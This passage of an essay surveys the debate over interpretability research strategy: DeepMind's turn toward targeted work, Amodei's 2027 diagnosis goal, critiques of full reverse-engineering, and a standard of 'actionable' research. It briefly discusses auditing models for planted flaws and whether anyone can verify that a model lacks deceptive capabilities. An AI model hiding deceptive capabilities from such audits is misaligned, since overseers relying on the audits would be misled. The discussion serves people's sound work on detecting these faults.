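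According to DeepMind's team, Lindsey's group in 2025 would start with an interesting question or a strange behaviour, then try features, probes, steering and other tools until it understood what was happening. Lindsey found objective tasks useful for checking the final result but not very helpful during the research, and was wary of focusing on them too much. DeepMind's team considers the group unusually successful at this exploratory work, but doubts that many other researchers could do as well with so few constraints.

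In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The goal is to find faults, but Amodei expected progress on features and circuits to make it possible. His larger hope was for a "brain scan" that developers could repeat after trying to fix a model, to check whether the fix had worked.

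Amodei was willing to "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). But he also thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, reliable diagnosis would come three to nine years after this AI. Amodei proposed speeding up interpretability research and using export controls to gain one or two years, which would not close even a three-year gap.

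The new priorities fit the 2027 goal better than the old ones, since a horizon of 6 to 18 months from December 2026 ends between June 2027 and June 2028. Tests on planted flaws, such as AuditBench, give little reason to think the goal is close.

### Breakthroughs, metrics and a disputed foundation

Some researchers worry that the targeted approach will prevent breakthroughs. One response to DeepMind's announcement was that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have had even less chance if they had considered only plans that could work within ten years. Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, cited the history of Venetian glassmaking in response to the same announcement. Orgad and colleagues summarise the argument as saying that researchers should follow their curiosity because nobody yet knows which techniques will be useful.

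Orgad and colleagues cite one example of exploratory interpretability work that later proved practical. In 2021, researchers proposed that a transformer's layers of neurons act as a memory, in which certain patterns in the text retrieve stored information. They didn't recommend any particular use for this idea, but by 2022 others had used it to develop methods for editing individual facts in a model. Because this took about a year, the example supports open exploration better than it supports a programme that may take decades.

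DeepMind's researchers agree that undirected work may produce the most important insights, but they think interpretability has too much of it because many researchers enjoy it most. Others in the discussion pointed out that most progress in the world comes from small improvements, and that curiosity also drove the development of the AI systems people now worry about.

The examples of Newton and Darwin are also selective, since we remember few of the people whose curiosity led nowhere. These examples are a reason not to demand a practical goal from every researcher, but they don't show that complete reverse-engineering is the best place to look for a breakthrough.

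Another critic thinks that proxy tasks will displace understanding. Under DeepMind's approach, research on a model's internals has to compete with black-box methods, which take less work. Projects that improve a metric will survive, possibly at the expense of those that teach researchers more about the model. The critic's example is natural language autoencoders, which may help with a safety task even though nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a particular claim.

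This is a real risk when the only measure of success is a benchmark score. It is smaller when researchers count a correct prediction as progress, as DeepMind's team does, because making one requires some understanding of the model. Lindsey leaves objective tasks until the end, which also gives researchers time to understand something before they have to show that it is useful.

The ambitious programme has faced harsher criticism. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that years of effort had failed to provide insight into AI behaviour because the research rested on the flawed assumption that people can reduce a network to mechanisms simple enough to understand. Hendrycks had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems in AI safety for this reason, and saw DeepMind's later change of direction as entirely foreseeable.

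The research did produce some insight, for example into how networks do modular addition and how Haiku gets from "Dallas" to "Austin". Hendrycks's criticism is stronger for whole models, because of Suzuki and Wang's theorem about the length of explanations. He also deserves some credit for making it before most of the disappointing results appeared. But those results mainly concern particular methods, and other methods might do better.

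### Judging research by the decisions it enables

Orgad and colleagues propose a standard that applies to both goals. They call interpretability research actionable if it leads people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability. They grade it by how precisely it specifies an action and how good the evidence is that the action works. A finding that the classifier may rely on artefacts would score low on both. A recommendation to paint out the token and retrain is precise, and a test at the hospital in Indiana could show whether it works.

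Some researchers think the field gives too little reason to do actionable interpretability work. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who marked them as not actionable enough. An earlier analysis of citations found that other researchers mostly cite interpretability papers for their ideas, and rarely because the papers changed how they train, design or evaluate models.

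Orgad and colleagues also want researchers to compare interpretability methods not only with each other but with ordinary alternatives such as prompting and further training, which often work better for steering language models. They think a method should work on more than one model and leave unrelated abilities intact, and that an explanation meant for doctors should help them make better decisions.

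Targeted search fits this standard well when it finds something, because the finding usually suggests a fix. A decision to release a model is a harder case because it depends partly on what the model doesn't contain. Orgad and colleagues question whether anyone can credibly claim that a model has no deceptive capabilities without understanding how it makes decisions, and they consider verifying such claims a largely unsolved problem.

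### How to divide the effort

Much of the disagreement is about how much time is left. Suppose full explanation has a 20% chance of succeeding after ten years of work, and a success has a 25% chance of coming in time to matter. Its overall chance of helping is then 5%. If a targeted project has a 50% chance of helping within a year, full explanation would have to do ten times as much good when it helps to be an equally good choice.

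AI could change this calculation by doing some of the research. Some defenders of full explanation think people should judge an approach by what it could achieve with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour. If AI reduced the ten years to three and raised the chance of finishing in time to 75%, the overall chance would be 15%, and full explanation would have to be worth only about three times as much as the targeted project. But faster AI progress also brings the deadline forward, so it could make full explanation more or less attractive.

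Most people in this dispute want to keep both kinds of research. DeepMind's team wants reverse-engineering to be one approach among many, and its advice is mainly about what the next researcher should work on. One sceptic thinks full understanding is unattainable but still wants most of the ambitious projects to continue, partly because they may be more useful for very different AI systems in future. Gao concedes that full understanding might be impossible but thinks the payoff justifies the attempt. Orgad and colleagues call exploratory work imperative, even though it doesn't meet their standard straight away.

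Researchers agree much less about how much of each kind of work there should be. DeepMind's researchers disagree among themselves about how much undirected work the field needs, and find it hard to tell whether too many people already work on reverse-engineering.
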